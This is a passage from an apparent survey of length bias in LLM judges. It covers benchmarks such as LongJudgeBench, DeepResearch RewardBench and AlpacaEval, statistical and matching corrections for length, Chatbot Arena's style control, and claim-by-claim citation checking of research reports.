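LongJudgeBench, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, measures how often LLM judges agree with human experts about long texts. It combines six datasets that cover research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, systematic reviews and long chains of reasoning. The texts average about 9,250 tokens. Chen and colleagues tested eight judge configurations, first with only the question and the text, and then with a rubric, reference material or both.

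Qwen3-Max with reference material had the highest average accuracy, at 67.4%. Only 12 of the 32 combinations of judge and setting exceeded 60%, and the mean was 56.4%. Rubrics raised average accuracy on research reports, from 54.8% to 70.8% on the older set of 200 Chinese reports but only from 41.8% to 47.9% on the newer set of 640 reports.

Chen and colleagues also divided each dataset into quarters by length and tested four of the stronger judges without giving them rubrics or references. The judges' accuracy generally fell from the shortest quarter to the longest for the newer research reports, the scientific surveys and the chains of reasoning. For the older research reports, it peaked in the second-shortest quarter. In creative writing, some judges were more accurate on the longest texts.

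This analysis shows where judges make more errors, not whether they favour length. A judge could be right 60% of the time in every quarter and still pick the longer text in most of its errors. A judge with no length preference could also be less accurate on long texts because it overlooks material in them. Measuring length bias would require sorting the same verdicts by whether the experts preferred the longer or the shorter text.

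Two failures that Chen and colleagues describe look like a preference for long text. One is the 12,000-token answer about the catalyst, which barely addressed the user's problem. In the other, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method Anthropic had recently released for exchanging data with AI tools. The answer ran to about 14,000 tokens and mostly described a different Anthropic service. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. But Qwen3-Max also confused the two services, so it might have given a high score to a short answer with the same mistake.

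The order in which judges see two texts can distort measurements of length bias. On the systematic reviews, swapping the texts changed the judges' verdicts in 21.1% to 55.6% of pairs, and GPT-5.2 was the least consistent. If the longer text comes first in 70% of pairs, a judge that always picks the first text will seem to favour length. Showing every pair in both orders prevents this, but it can also make a real length bias look smaller. Suppose a judge decides half of the pairs by position alone and has a length bias of 40 points on the rest. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy on the pairs decided by position is 50% whether the longer or the shorter text is better, so its measured length bias is 20 points.

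### Comparing reports of similar length

A benchmark can also keep judges from gaining much by favouring length if it compares only reports of similar length. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. They collected reports on the same questions from many AI systems and scored them with the rubrics and LLM judges of two existing benchmarks. They then removed all web addresses, measured the reports, and kept only groups of reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. They also dropped groups with large differences in score, which would have been too easy.

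Three annotators with doctoral training independently ranked the reports in each remaining group. Their initial agreement was 63%, and discussion raised it to about 85%. Liu and colleagues discarded groups on which the annotators couldn't agree. The final benchmark has 331 groups: 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. Together they contain 866 reports, mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long.

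Liu and colleagues tested general language models and reward models as judges. Reward models are trained to score text, usually so that developers can use the scores to train other models. The table shows how often some of these judges picked the best report in a group of four, and how often they put all four in the right order.

| Judge | Type | Best of 2 (%) | Best of 3 (%) | Best of 4 (%) | Full order of 4 (%) |
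|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | Language model | 87.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language model | 81.9 | 91.3 | 81.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Language model | 81.3 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 80.0 | 62.3 | 54.5 | 21.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Reward model | 68.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 30.3 |
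| Llama 3.1 70B RM | Reward model | 66.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| ArmoRM 8B | Reward model | 58.8 | 63.0 | 57.6 | 30.3 |
| Random choice | | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 4.2 |

The language models in the table chose the better report in at least 80% of pairs, so they must have used something other than a large difference in length. GPT-4.1's score may be slightly inflated, because Liu and colleagues had used it in an early stage of scoring some of the reports. The reward models did much worse on pairs, possibly because they could no longer use length as a clue, but Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to a lack of training on research reports. Testing the same models on pairs of unequal length would help to separate these explanations.

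The language models did much worse when they graded each report separately. Qwen3-235B Instruct ordered only 52.5% of pairs correctly this way, little better than chance. The separate grades tended to cluster at 80 and 85, which produced many ties.

Liu and colleagues also compared the judges' accuracy with and without web addresses in the reports. The language models' accuracy was virtually unchanged, and the reward models' changed only slightly. Redirect URLs can therefore greatly inflate a token count without necessarily affecting a judge's choice much.

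Like other ways of controlling for length, matching reports by length can hide the benefit of useful content. If one system takes 6,000 words to give twelve useful facts and another takes 3,000 to give six, the 10% rule excludes the comparison. The benchmark therefore measures how well judges do when length is no help, but not how they weigh a large difference in length against a difference in quality. AlpacaEval keeps such comparisons and corrects for length statistically.

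Matching also reduces the sample to only 33 groups of four, so a single group changes a judge's score by 3 percentage points. These groups may be unusual, too. When a system that usually writes briefly matches a wordy one in length, it may have found more than usual on that question, or the wordy system may have found less.

The control also doesn't seem to have worked in every case. Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts and attributed four of them (7.7%) to structure or length. In their example, which is also about Streamable HTTP, one report is 6.2 kilobytes and the other 27.0. The 10% rule applies after web addresses are removed, so links might explain part of the gap, but the longer report also contained diagrams and blocks of code. According to their table, the longer report was worse, but DeepSeek-V3 preferred it for its diagrams, code and clear headings. (In their text, they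 describe the other report as the longer one, but the table fits the error they describe.) Most of the other errors came from judging the reports by criteria that weren't in the rubric. Since the benchmark was designed to limit length differences, the 7.7% is weak evidence of how common length bias is elsewhere.

### When longer text scores lower

Some judges seem to penalise long text. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* compared four commercial systems on 100 questions in August and September 2025, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows GPT-4o's scores from 0 to 4, with the systems ordered by report length. A high score for redundancy means little repetition.

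| System | Mean tokens | Comprehensiveness | Coherence | Clarity | Insight | Overall quality | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.16 | 3.60 | 3.46 | 2.96 | 3.07 | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.80 | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.38 | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.43 | 3.01 | 3.28 | 3.52 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.50 | 3.22 | 2.93 | 3.15 |

Gemini wrote the longest reports and got the lowest score for overall quality, although it came first for clarity and second for comprehensiveness and insight. Its four specific scores average 3.38, the second highest of the four systems, but its overall score is 0.45 points below that average. The gap is 0.23 points for Perplexity and 0.05 for OpenAI, while Qwen's overall score is slightly above its average. The developers suspect that the judge penalised Gemini partly for length.

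The way they prepared the judge makes this plausible. They adjusted its instructions until its scores came close to those of three human experts on 120 reports, all written by Qwen. The lengths of Qwen's reports in the main test had a standard deviation of only 778 tokens. If the 120 reports were similar, hardly any were as long as Gemini's average, so the comparison with the experts doesn't show whether the judge agrees with people at that length.

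Gemini's reports also had the lowest scores for coherence and redundancy, and a judge could reasonably lower the overall grade for a repetitive report. The results cover only four systems and include no test that varies length alone, so they can't show whether the penalty was deserved or biased. They also don't show that shorter reports are better, since Perplexity's very short reports came third.

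For the redundancy score, the judge rates up to 30 pairs of paragraphs per report from 0 to 4, where 4 means the two paragraphs repeat no viewpoints, examples or expressions. The report's score is the average of these ratings. The developers leave out the first and last paragraphs, where some repetition is normal.

Because the score is an average over pairs, exact copies barely lower it in a long report. Suppose a report has 60 paragraphs, and half of them are copies of the other half. Of the 1,770 possible pairs, 30 match exactly and score 0. If all the others score 4, the average is still 3.93. A random sample of 30 pairs would include none of the matching pairs about 60% of the time. Gemini's score of 3.15 must therefore reflect partial overlap across many pairs, which may include paragraphs that legitimately discuss the same subject from different angles.

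Programs that assess translations also penalise length. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied quality estimation metrics, which score a translation without comparing it to a reference translation. They started with the first of five consecutive passages from a professionally translated document, each one or two sentences long, and added the others one at a time. They treated the translations as error-free because their quality was so high, but by the fifth passage, scores had fallen by 1.5 to 8.5 points out of 100, depending on the metric and the language. Scores fell for two specialised metrics and for two methods that use Gemini as a judge.

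A second experiment compared shorter and longer translations of the same text after two bilingual reviewers had confirmed that their quality was comparable. The specialised metrics scored the shorter one higher in 50.4% to 60.4% of cases on average, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. An unbiased metric would do so in 50%. Because the lower end of this range is almost unbiased, this experiment is weaker evidence of a length penalty than the first.

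Zhang and colleagues trace the penalty to one metric's training data, in which long translations without errors were rare. The metric therefore learned to predict more errors in longer text. When they trained it on errors relative to length instead of total errors, most of the penalty disappeared.

The same mechanism could affect judges of research reports. A judge that adds up faults will tend to mark down a long report, which has more places for them, while one that adds up covered points will tend to reward it. But the translations were no more than about 500 tokens long, and it is unknown whether the penalty keeps growing at 10,000 tokens.

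Older metrics that compare an answer's wording with a reference answer can also penalise length. Suppose the reference and the answer each have 100 words, and 60 of them match. Precision, the share of the answer that matches, and recall, the share of the reference that it covers, are both 60%. Adding 100 correct words that aren't in the reference cuts precision to 30% and leaves recall unchanged, so the F1 score, which combines the two, falls from 0.60 to 0.40. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that word-matching metrics tended to penalise longer answers. It found no significant length bias in LLM judges, but the answers it tested were only about a paragraph long.

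### What human experts prefer

Most tests of LLM judges treat human preferences as the correct answer. If people also favour long text, a judge that matches their preferences perfectly will have a measured length bias of zero. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that human annotators, like language models, tend to prefer longer answers.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied what experts' preferences between research reports reflect. Five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, ranked sets of three reports on computer science questions. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank. Two experts ranked each set, which gave 600 comparisons between pairs of reports. The two experts agreed on only 55.0% of these comparisons, where a tie declared by just one of them counted as a disagreement.

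Hwang and colleagues compared the rankings with scores from an LLM judge, two of which are relevant to length. Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question, so off-topic padding lowers it. Answer recall is the share of expected points the report covers, so useful additions raise it.

Neither score predicted the experts' preferences well. Across the 600 comparisons, relevance matched the expert's verdict (a win for either report or a tie) 34.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the three outcomes. Recall matched it 47.3% of the time. In two smaller studies, where the experts worked on questions closer to their own fields, recall matched their preferences in about 25% of comparisons.

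Poor scoring by the LLM judge explains only part of the weak link. When the same experts rated coverage directly, the judge's recall score agreed with them in about 60% of comparisons. The experts' overall preferences also depended on other qualities, which they weighed differently. One expert's preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another put much more weight on whether the citations supported the claims.

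Hwang and colleagues didn't test the effect of length, but their results mean that an overall preference for one of two reports isn't good evidence of whether the longer one covers more or contains padding. They recommend using overall preferences to compare systems, and asking experts separately about qualities such as coverage.

Specific questions also help people agree. Zhao and colleagues had three experts compare the logic of 200 pairs of reports. On average, two experts agreed 70.1% of the time without a rubric and 81.7% of the time with questions written for each pair. The improvement doesn't show that the experts had been relying on length, and it couldn't reveal a bias that all three shared. Testing for a length bias would require showing readers a report and a padded version of it, as Zhao and colleagues did with their LLM judges.

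## AlpacaEval: correcting a comparison for length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares pairs of short chatbot answers. Chatbots could raise their scores by writing more, so in 2024 its developers added a statistical correction that estimates how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of human voters, and researchers still use it. The correction is less suitable for research reports, because some systems' reports are nearly always longer than others', and much of the extra length is additional content.

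### How chatbots gained from writing more

AlpacaEval began as a quick test for the developers of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. It has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people asked Alpaca's public demo. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then receives both answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

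At first AlpacaEval's developers didn't control for length, because the data they had analysed showed similar biases in people. This became a problem when AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard and model developers had a reason to exploit the judge's preferences. To measure the effect, Dubois and colleagues ran six models with their standard prompts, then asked them to be as concise as possible, and then to give as much detail as possible. The table shows their win rates in percent, before and after the correction.

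| Model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Standard, before | Standard, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
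| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Before the correction, one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. The correction reduces that swing to about 10 points. Claude 2.1 still scores 12 points higher when verbose than when concise, but some of that gap may be deserved, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

### The correction step by step

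The correction uses logistic regression, which converts a sum of terms into a probability. Because the baseline is always the same model, the formula for the probability that the tested model wins on a given instruction can be written as

logistic(*θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d* / *s*) + *ψ* × *γ*),

where logistic(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). The symbols have the following meanings:

- *θ* is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline.
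- *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and *s* is the standard deviation of this difference across instructions.
- tanh is a function that compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1, so each further increase in length matters less.
- *φ* is the strength of the association between length and winning for this model.
- *γ* is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and *ψ* is how much that difficulty affects the tested model's chances.

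Dubois and colleagues first estimate *γ* for every instruction, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then estimate *θ*, *φ* and *ψ* for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the older scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each of the 805 instructions, and average the results to get the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a model has *θ* = −0.4, *φ* = 0.8 and *ψ* = 0.5, and an instruction has *γ* = 0.2. The model's answer has 3,000 characters, the baseline's has 2,000, and *s* is 1,000. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the sum is −0.4 + 0.61 + 0.1 = 0.31, which gives a 58% chance of winning. If the answers were equally long, the length term would be zero, the sum would be −0.3 and the chance would be 43%. If the model's answer had 4,000 characters, the chance would be 62%, so the first 1,000 additional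 characters add 15 percentage points and the next 1,000 add 4.

A developer could try to exploit this correction by cutting the model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%. They therefore added a weak penalty on large values of *φ*, which makes the regression attribute a result to the model before attributing it to length. The penalty reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of ordinary models.

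### Agreement with human votes

Dubois and colleagues checked the result against Chatbot Arena, a website where people give an instruction to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the length correction. The increase was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

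Models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters per answer, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved up 20 places. A version of Mistral tuned by the company Snorkel averaged 2,616 characters, and it fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained on feedback about which answers people or other models prefer, as one would expect if the judge's length bias had helped their developers.

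Two simpler corrections did less well. Dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference gave a correlation of 0.96. Averaging separately over the instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less gave 0.95. This second method also made the score very easy to manipulate by cutting answers short.

Agreement with the Arena suggests that length had distorted the LLM judge's ranking more than the voters'. It doesn't prove that the corrected scores are free of length bias, because the voters may favour long answers too.

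Researchers now often report both raw and length-controlled win rates, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) tested several ways of training a small model on preferences. Most raised the model's raw win rate, but many lowered its length-controlled win rate.

### When a model never writes short answers

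The regression can estimate how length affects a model's chances of winning only if the model's answers vary in length relative to the baseline's. Statisticians call this condition positivity, or overlap. If a model always writes more than the baseline, none of its answers show how it would do at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether the condition holds.

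If a model's answers are on average 5,000 characters longer than the baseline's and *s* is 1,000, nearly all the values of tanh(*d* / *s*) lie between 0.99 and 1, so the length term is practically a constant. If the model wins 70% of the time and instruction difficulty plays no role, *θ* + *φ* must be about 0.85. The data fit equally well with *θ* = 0.85 and *φ* = 0, which implies that the model would also win 70% of the time at equal length, or with *θ* = 0 and *φ* = 0.85, which implies that it would win only 50%. The penalty on *φ* pushes the estimate towards the first solution, but it is weak, so a few unusual answers could shift the estimate in either direction.

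D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened when they trained a Llama 3 model in 20 different ways. One version wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than the original model, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain. On MixEval-Hard, a test with known correct answers, it gained at most 2.5 points, while the best version gained 7.7. But the gap between these two versions was much smaller on a later edition of the test, so the example is only suggestive.

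The experiment with verbose prompts partly addresses the objection. When GPT-4 Turbo gave more detail, its corrected score stayed within two points of 50%, so the correction seems to handle moderately longer answers well. Hu and colleagues tested larger differences in length by having the same model answer AlpacaEval's instructions within five ranges of word count. The baseline answers averaged 364 words.

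| Required words | Mean words | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

Up to 800 words, the corrected scores stay between 44% and 54%, as expected if the same model does about equally well at equal length. In the last range, the raw win rate falls by 4 points, but the corrected one falls by 18. Hu and colleagues say that excessive length can make answers less consistent, which could explain the 4-point fall. The 18-point fall looks more like a failure of the correction, since few of these answers can have been close to the baseline's length.

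D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking models for shorter or longer answers whenever the models' answers don't overlap in length. The comparison would then use actual short answers instead of a guess about them.

### Credit for content that needs space

Hu and colleagues argue that even with good overlap, setting the length term to zero can remove the benefit of useful content. They base this objection on a theory of what a win rate measures, which treats an answer's quality as the sum of two parts. Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts the answer regardless of its length, and depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

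They tested the theory by using prompts to change one part at a time. With information mass roughly constant, GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers fell well below 50% when they prompted it for biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic answers, or for broad and unrelated details. It rose when they prompted for sound reasoning. When they varied only the amount of information, concise answers lost to ordinary ones. Prompting for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised the win rate to 70.2%.

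These experiments show that both parts matter to the judge, but they don't establish Hu and colleagues' assumption that the two simply add up. The stronger evidence for their objection comes from 25 tech industry workers who compared the same answers. The table shows how often each type of GPT-4 answer beat the baseline.

| Type of answer | Human votes (%) | LLM judge, raw (%) | LLM judge, length-controlled (%) |
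|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers two to one, but their corrected scores are no better than those of ordinary ones. The corrected scores differ from the human votes by 16 points on average, and the raw scores by 4. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, and the raw score was again closer to the human votes for every type of answer.

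One reply is that the correction is meant to estimate which answers people would prefer at equal length, not which they actually prefer. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that this is what one wants to know. The human votes may also be biased by length, so part of the 16-point gap could be bias that the correction rightly removed.

The result also doesn't contradict the higher correlation with Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena ranks different models, each with its usual style, while Hu and colleagues varied how much content one model put into its answers. A correction can improve the ranking of models and still undervalue an answer that is longer because it says more.

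### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues prefer to make lengths similar before the judge sees the answers. Their method, AdapAlpaca, uses the GPT-4 answers from the five word ranges as baselines. If the tested model writes 500 words, its answer is compared with the GPT-4 answer of 400 to 600 words.

Against these matched opponents, the detailed, relevant and logical answers won 58.9% of human votes instead of 66.7%. Their lead over 50% shrank by nearly half when the opponent could also write more. The LLM judge gave them 57.8%, and its results for all three types of answer were within about a point of the human votes.

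The match is still rough, because an answer of 20 words and one of 190 fall into the same range. This may be one reason concise answers won only 29.6% of the human votes even against matched opponents. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes GPT-4 writes equally well at every length.

Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and tends to make it write more. For the largest Tülu 2 model, this training raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the usual baseline. The win rate rose by 7.0 points when AdapAlpaca compared the model's answers with others of similar length, so most of the improvement remained.

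An evaluator who can't generate new baselines can instead compare only pairs of responses that are already similar in length, as DeepResearch RewardBench does. The result can depend on the length difference allowed. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared two methods for answering questions from retrieved documents. On computer science questions, one method won 57.4% of all pairs, but 50.0% when the answers could differ by at most 200 characters and 44.8% when the limit was 50. On materials science questions, its win rate stayed between 54.8% and 58.9% whatever the limit. The study set the 200-character limit before the test, which prevented choosing a limit afterwards to get the most favourable result.

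Matching and regression can also disagree. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, applied both to AlpacaEval answers from recent models, using three LLM judges. Matching kept only answers within 25% of the baseline's length. Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B under every judge, with or without a correction, so its longer answers don't explain the win. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 43% less than Qwen3-235B and lost to it under all three judges before any correction. After correction, the winner depended on the judge and the method. One judge ranked two Gemini models in opposite orders after matching and after regression.

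### Chatbot Arena's control for style

Human votes can need a correction too. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced one in August 2024. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain that they wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

The Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which every model has a strength, and the probability that A beats B is the logistic function of A's strength minus B's. Li and colleagues added four terms to this difference, one each for answer length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the effects of these features together with the strengths, which then give a ranking adjusted for style.

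They measure the difference in length as (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the token counts of the two answers. The value is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both gaps of 20 tokens the same.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. Li and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of length from the effects of qualities that accompany it. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

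Similar corrections have spread. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (the website now called Arena), extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares training methods using the length adjustment built into Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark with LLM judges.

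According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company noticed in August 2025 that style affects votes differently for answers based on web search than for ordinary chat. It made the Bradley–Terry model without style terms the default for its Search leaderboard while it studied the difference. In May 2026 it added corrections for two other biases to several leaderboards, including Search. One is a tendency to favour the model on the left.

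### Applying the corrections to research reports

Arena's decision about search is a reason not to apply a length effect from chat to research reports. An evaluator would have to estimate the effect again from reports, where the lack of overlap is often severe.

In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues found that Gemini's reports averaged 7,519 words and Perplexity's 1,829. If lengths were independent and followed a bell curve, the two systems' reports would be within 1,000 words of each other on only about 3 of the 101 tasks. For Gemini and ChatGPT, whose averages are closer, the number would be about 17. A win rate based on 17 pairs has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

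Regression would use all 101 tasks, but it would have to extrapolate. The correction requires a prediction at tanh(*d* / *s*) = 0, and for Gemini and Perplexity about 84% of the values would lie between 0.80 and 1.00. The 101 tasks are also too few. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) states that a length-controlled win rate requires about 400 items per comparison, while DRBench Pro has 144 questions and DEER has 50.

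Arena's method handles pairs of systems whose response lengths don't overlap somewhat better, because it estimates one length effect for all systems. It can then use pairs with similar lengths to estimate the effect for those without overlap. This only works if length has the same effect for every system, which is doubtful if one system uses extra words for findings and another uses them for background.

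Many report benchmarks give scores instead of comparing pairs, and regression can correct these scores for length too. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) models a judge's score as a sum of effects for the writing method, the model and the length of the text, then removes the length effect. RubricAtlas uses a similar regression. If a system scores higher because it finds more information, both methods still attribute part of that gain to length.

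Another approach is to change the judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) identified a pattern in LLM judges' internal activity that represents length, and removed it. This lowered a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, slightly past zero. The method doesn't need systems whose outputs overlap in length, but it needs access to the judge's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models.

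The most direct way to compare systems' reports at equal length is to set a length limit in the prompt. This produces the missing overlap in length, so the comparison uses actual reports instead of estimates of what a system might have written. Each system can also choose which findings to include within the limit. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-4's answers with a limit of 200 to 400 words, close to their usual length, had a 47.3% win rate against its ordinary answers, so the limit itself seems to have hurt them little.

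A limit has a larger effect when it is far from a system's usual length, and the choice of limit can favour one system. In DRBench Pro, a target of 1,200 words cut Qwen3.8 Max's lead over Gemma 4 31B almost in half. The result shows which system makes better use of 1,200 words. That is useful to a reader with little time, but it is weaker evidence about the reports that users normally receive. Some systems may also ignore the limit, so the evaluator still has to measure prose length.

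An evaluator can learn more by running every system at its default length and at two or three word limits, such as 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000. If the same system wins each time, length doesn't explain its lead. If one system wins at 1,500 words and another at 6,000, the better choice depends on how much the reader wants to read, and a single corrected score would hide that.

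## Counting supported claims instead of tokens

An evaluator can list the claims in a report, check each one and count how many are supported, instead of correcting scores for length. In studies that do this, systems that make more claims often get a larger share of them wrong, though a few make many claims with few errors.

### How to check a report claim by claim

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method that other researchers have adopted. First, a language model lists each statement in the report with the web address cited for it. It then merges statements that cite the same page for exactly the same fact, so a finding repeated in the summary counts once. Next, a program downloads the text of each cited page, and the model decides whether that text supports the statement.

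This gives two numbers. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose page supports the statement, and effective citations are the average number of supported citations per report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still uses both. Accuracy is an average of each report's share, as the formulas in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* show, so a report with five citations counts as much as one with 100. If all five citations in the first report and 50 of the 100 in the second support their statements, the average accuracy is 75%, although only 52% of all the citations do.

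Neither number measures whether the report answers the question. To measure that, the evaluator also has to take a list of points that a good answer must contain, such as an expert-written rubric, and calculate what share of them the report covers.

Checking a claim against its cited page shows whether the page supports it, not whether it is true. The page may be wrong, or a true claim may cite the wrong page. *ReportBench* checks cited statements against their sources and uncited ones against the web. In OpenAI's reports, 78.9% of the cited statements matched their source, while 95.8% of the uncited ones were correct. This may be because systems leave common knowledge uncited, and common knowledge is usually right.

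*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares every statement with every source the system lists. This separates claims that no listed source supports from claims that cite the wrong one. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The full comparison finds ten pairs in which a source supports a statement. The answer cites only four of these, so its "citation thoroughness" is 40%.

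### Supported claims per 1,000 words

Dividing the number of supported claims by prose length shows how many a reader gets for the time spent reading. The table compares three invented reports on the same question.

| Report | Words | Claims | Supported claims | Supported per 1,000 words | Needed points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 75 | 60 (80%) | 20 | 16 of 20 |
| B | 8,000 | 75 | 60 (80%) | 7.5 | 16 of 20 |
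| C | 300 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 30 | 4 of 20 |

Reports A and B contain the same number of supported claims and cover the same number of needed points, but B is 5,000 words longer, which adds about 20 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. A is the better report unless the extra words include explanations that a beginner would want.

Report C has the highest density and no errors, but it leaves out 16 of the 20 points. A system can reach a high density by stating only a few easy facts, so density is useful mainly for comparing reports that cover about the same points.

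### More citations and more errors

Sharma and colleagues write that Gemini produces 111 citations with 81% accuracy and Perplexity produces 31 with 90% accuracy. If these figures are right, Gemini produces about 90 correct and 21 incorrect citations, and Perplexity about 28 correct and 3 incorrect.

However, they don't describe how anyone checked these citations, and the figures match those of Du and colleagues, who report 111.21 supported citations at 81.44% accuracy for Gemini and 31.26 at 90.24% for Perplexity. These counts exclude unsupported citations, so the total number of citations is higher.

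| What 111 and 31 count | Gemini supported | Gemini unsupported | Perplexity supported | Perplexity unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 90 | 21 | 28 | 3 |
| Supported citations only | 111 | 25 | 31 | 3 |

On both readings, Gemini has more than three times as many supported citations as Perplexity and about seven times as many unsupported ones. About 78% of Gemini's additional citations are supported. A reader who plans to check every source may prefer the larger collection, but 25 unsupported citations are a greater risk than 3 for anyone who will rely on the report without checking it.

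OpenAI and Gemini are closer in the number of cited statements. In *ReportBench*, OpenAI's reports averaged 88.2, eight fewer than Gemini's. Based on the published match rates, about 70 statements per report matched the source for both, while about 19 didn't for OpenAI and about 26 didn't for Gemini. Gemini's reports therefore had eight more cited statements but almost no more supported ones.

These comparisons are between different products, but *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) compares two versions of one research system, both running on GPT-5. One version also keeps a map of the facts it has found and uses it to look for gaps. The map raised the number of supported citations from 66 to 80 per report, while accuracy, the share of citations that are supported, fell from 61.2% to 57.6%. Dividing supported citations by accuracy shows that the total rose by roughly 30 per report, of which about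 14 were supported and 17 weren't. The paper attributes the fall in accuracy mainly to the checking method, which tests each citation separately. If a claim combines facts from two pages, neither page supports all of it, so both citations fail.

### Accuracy, insight and length in MiroEval

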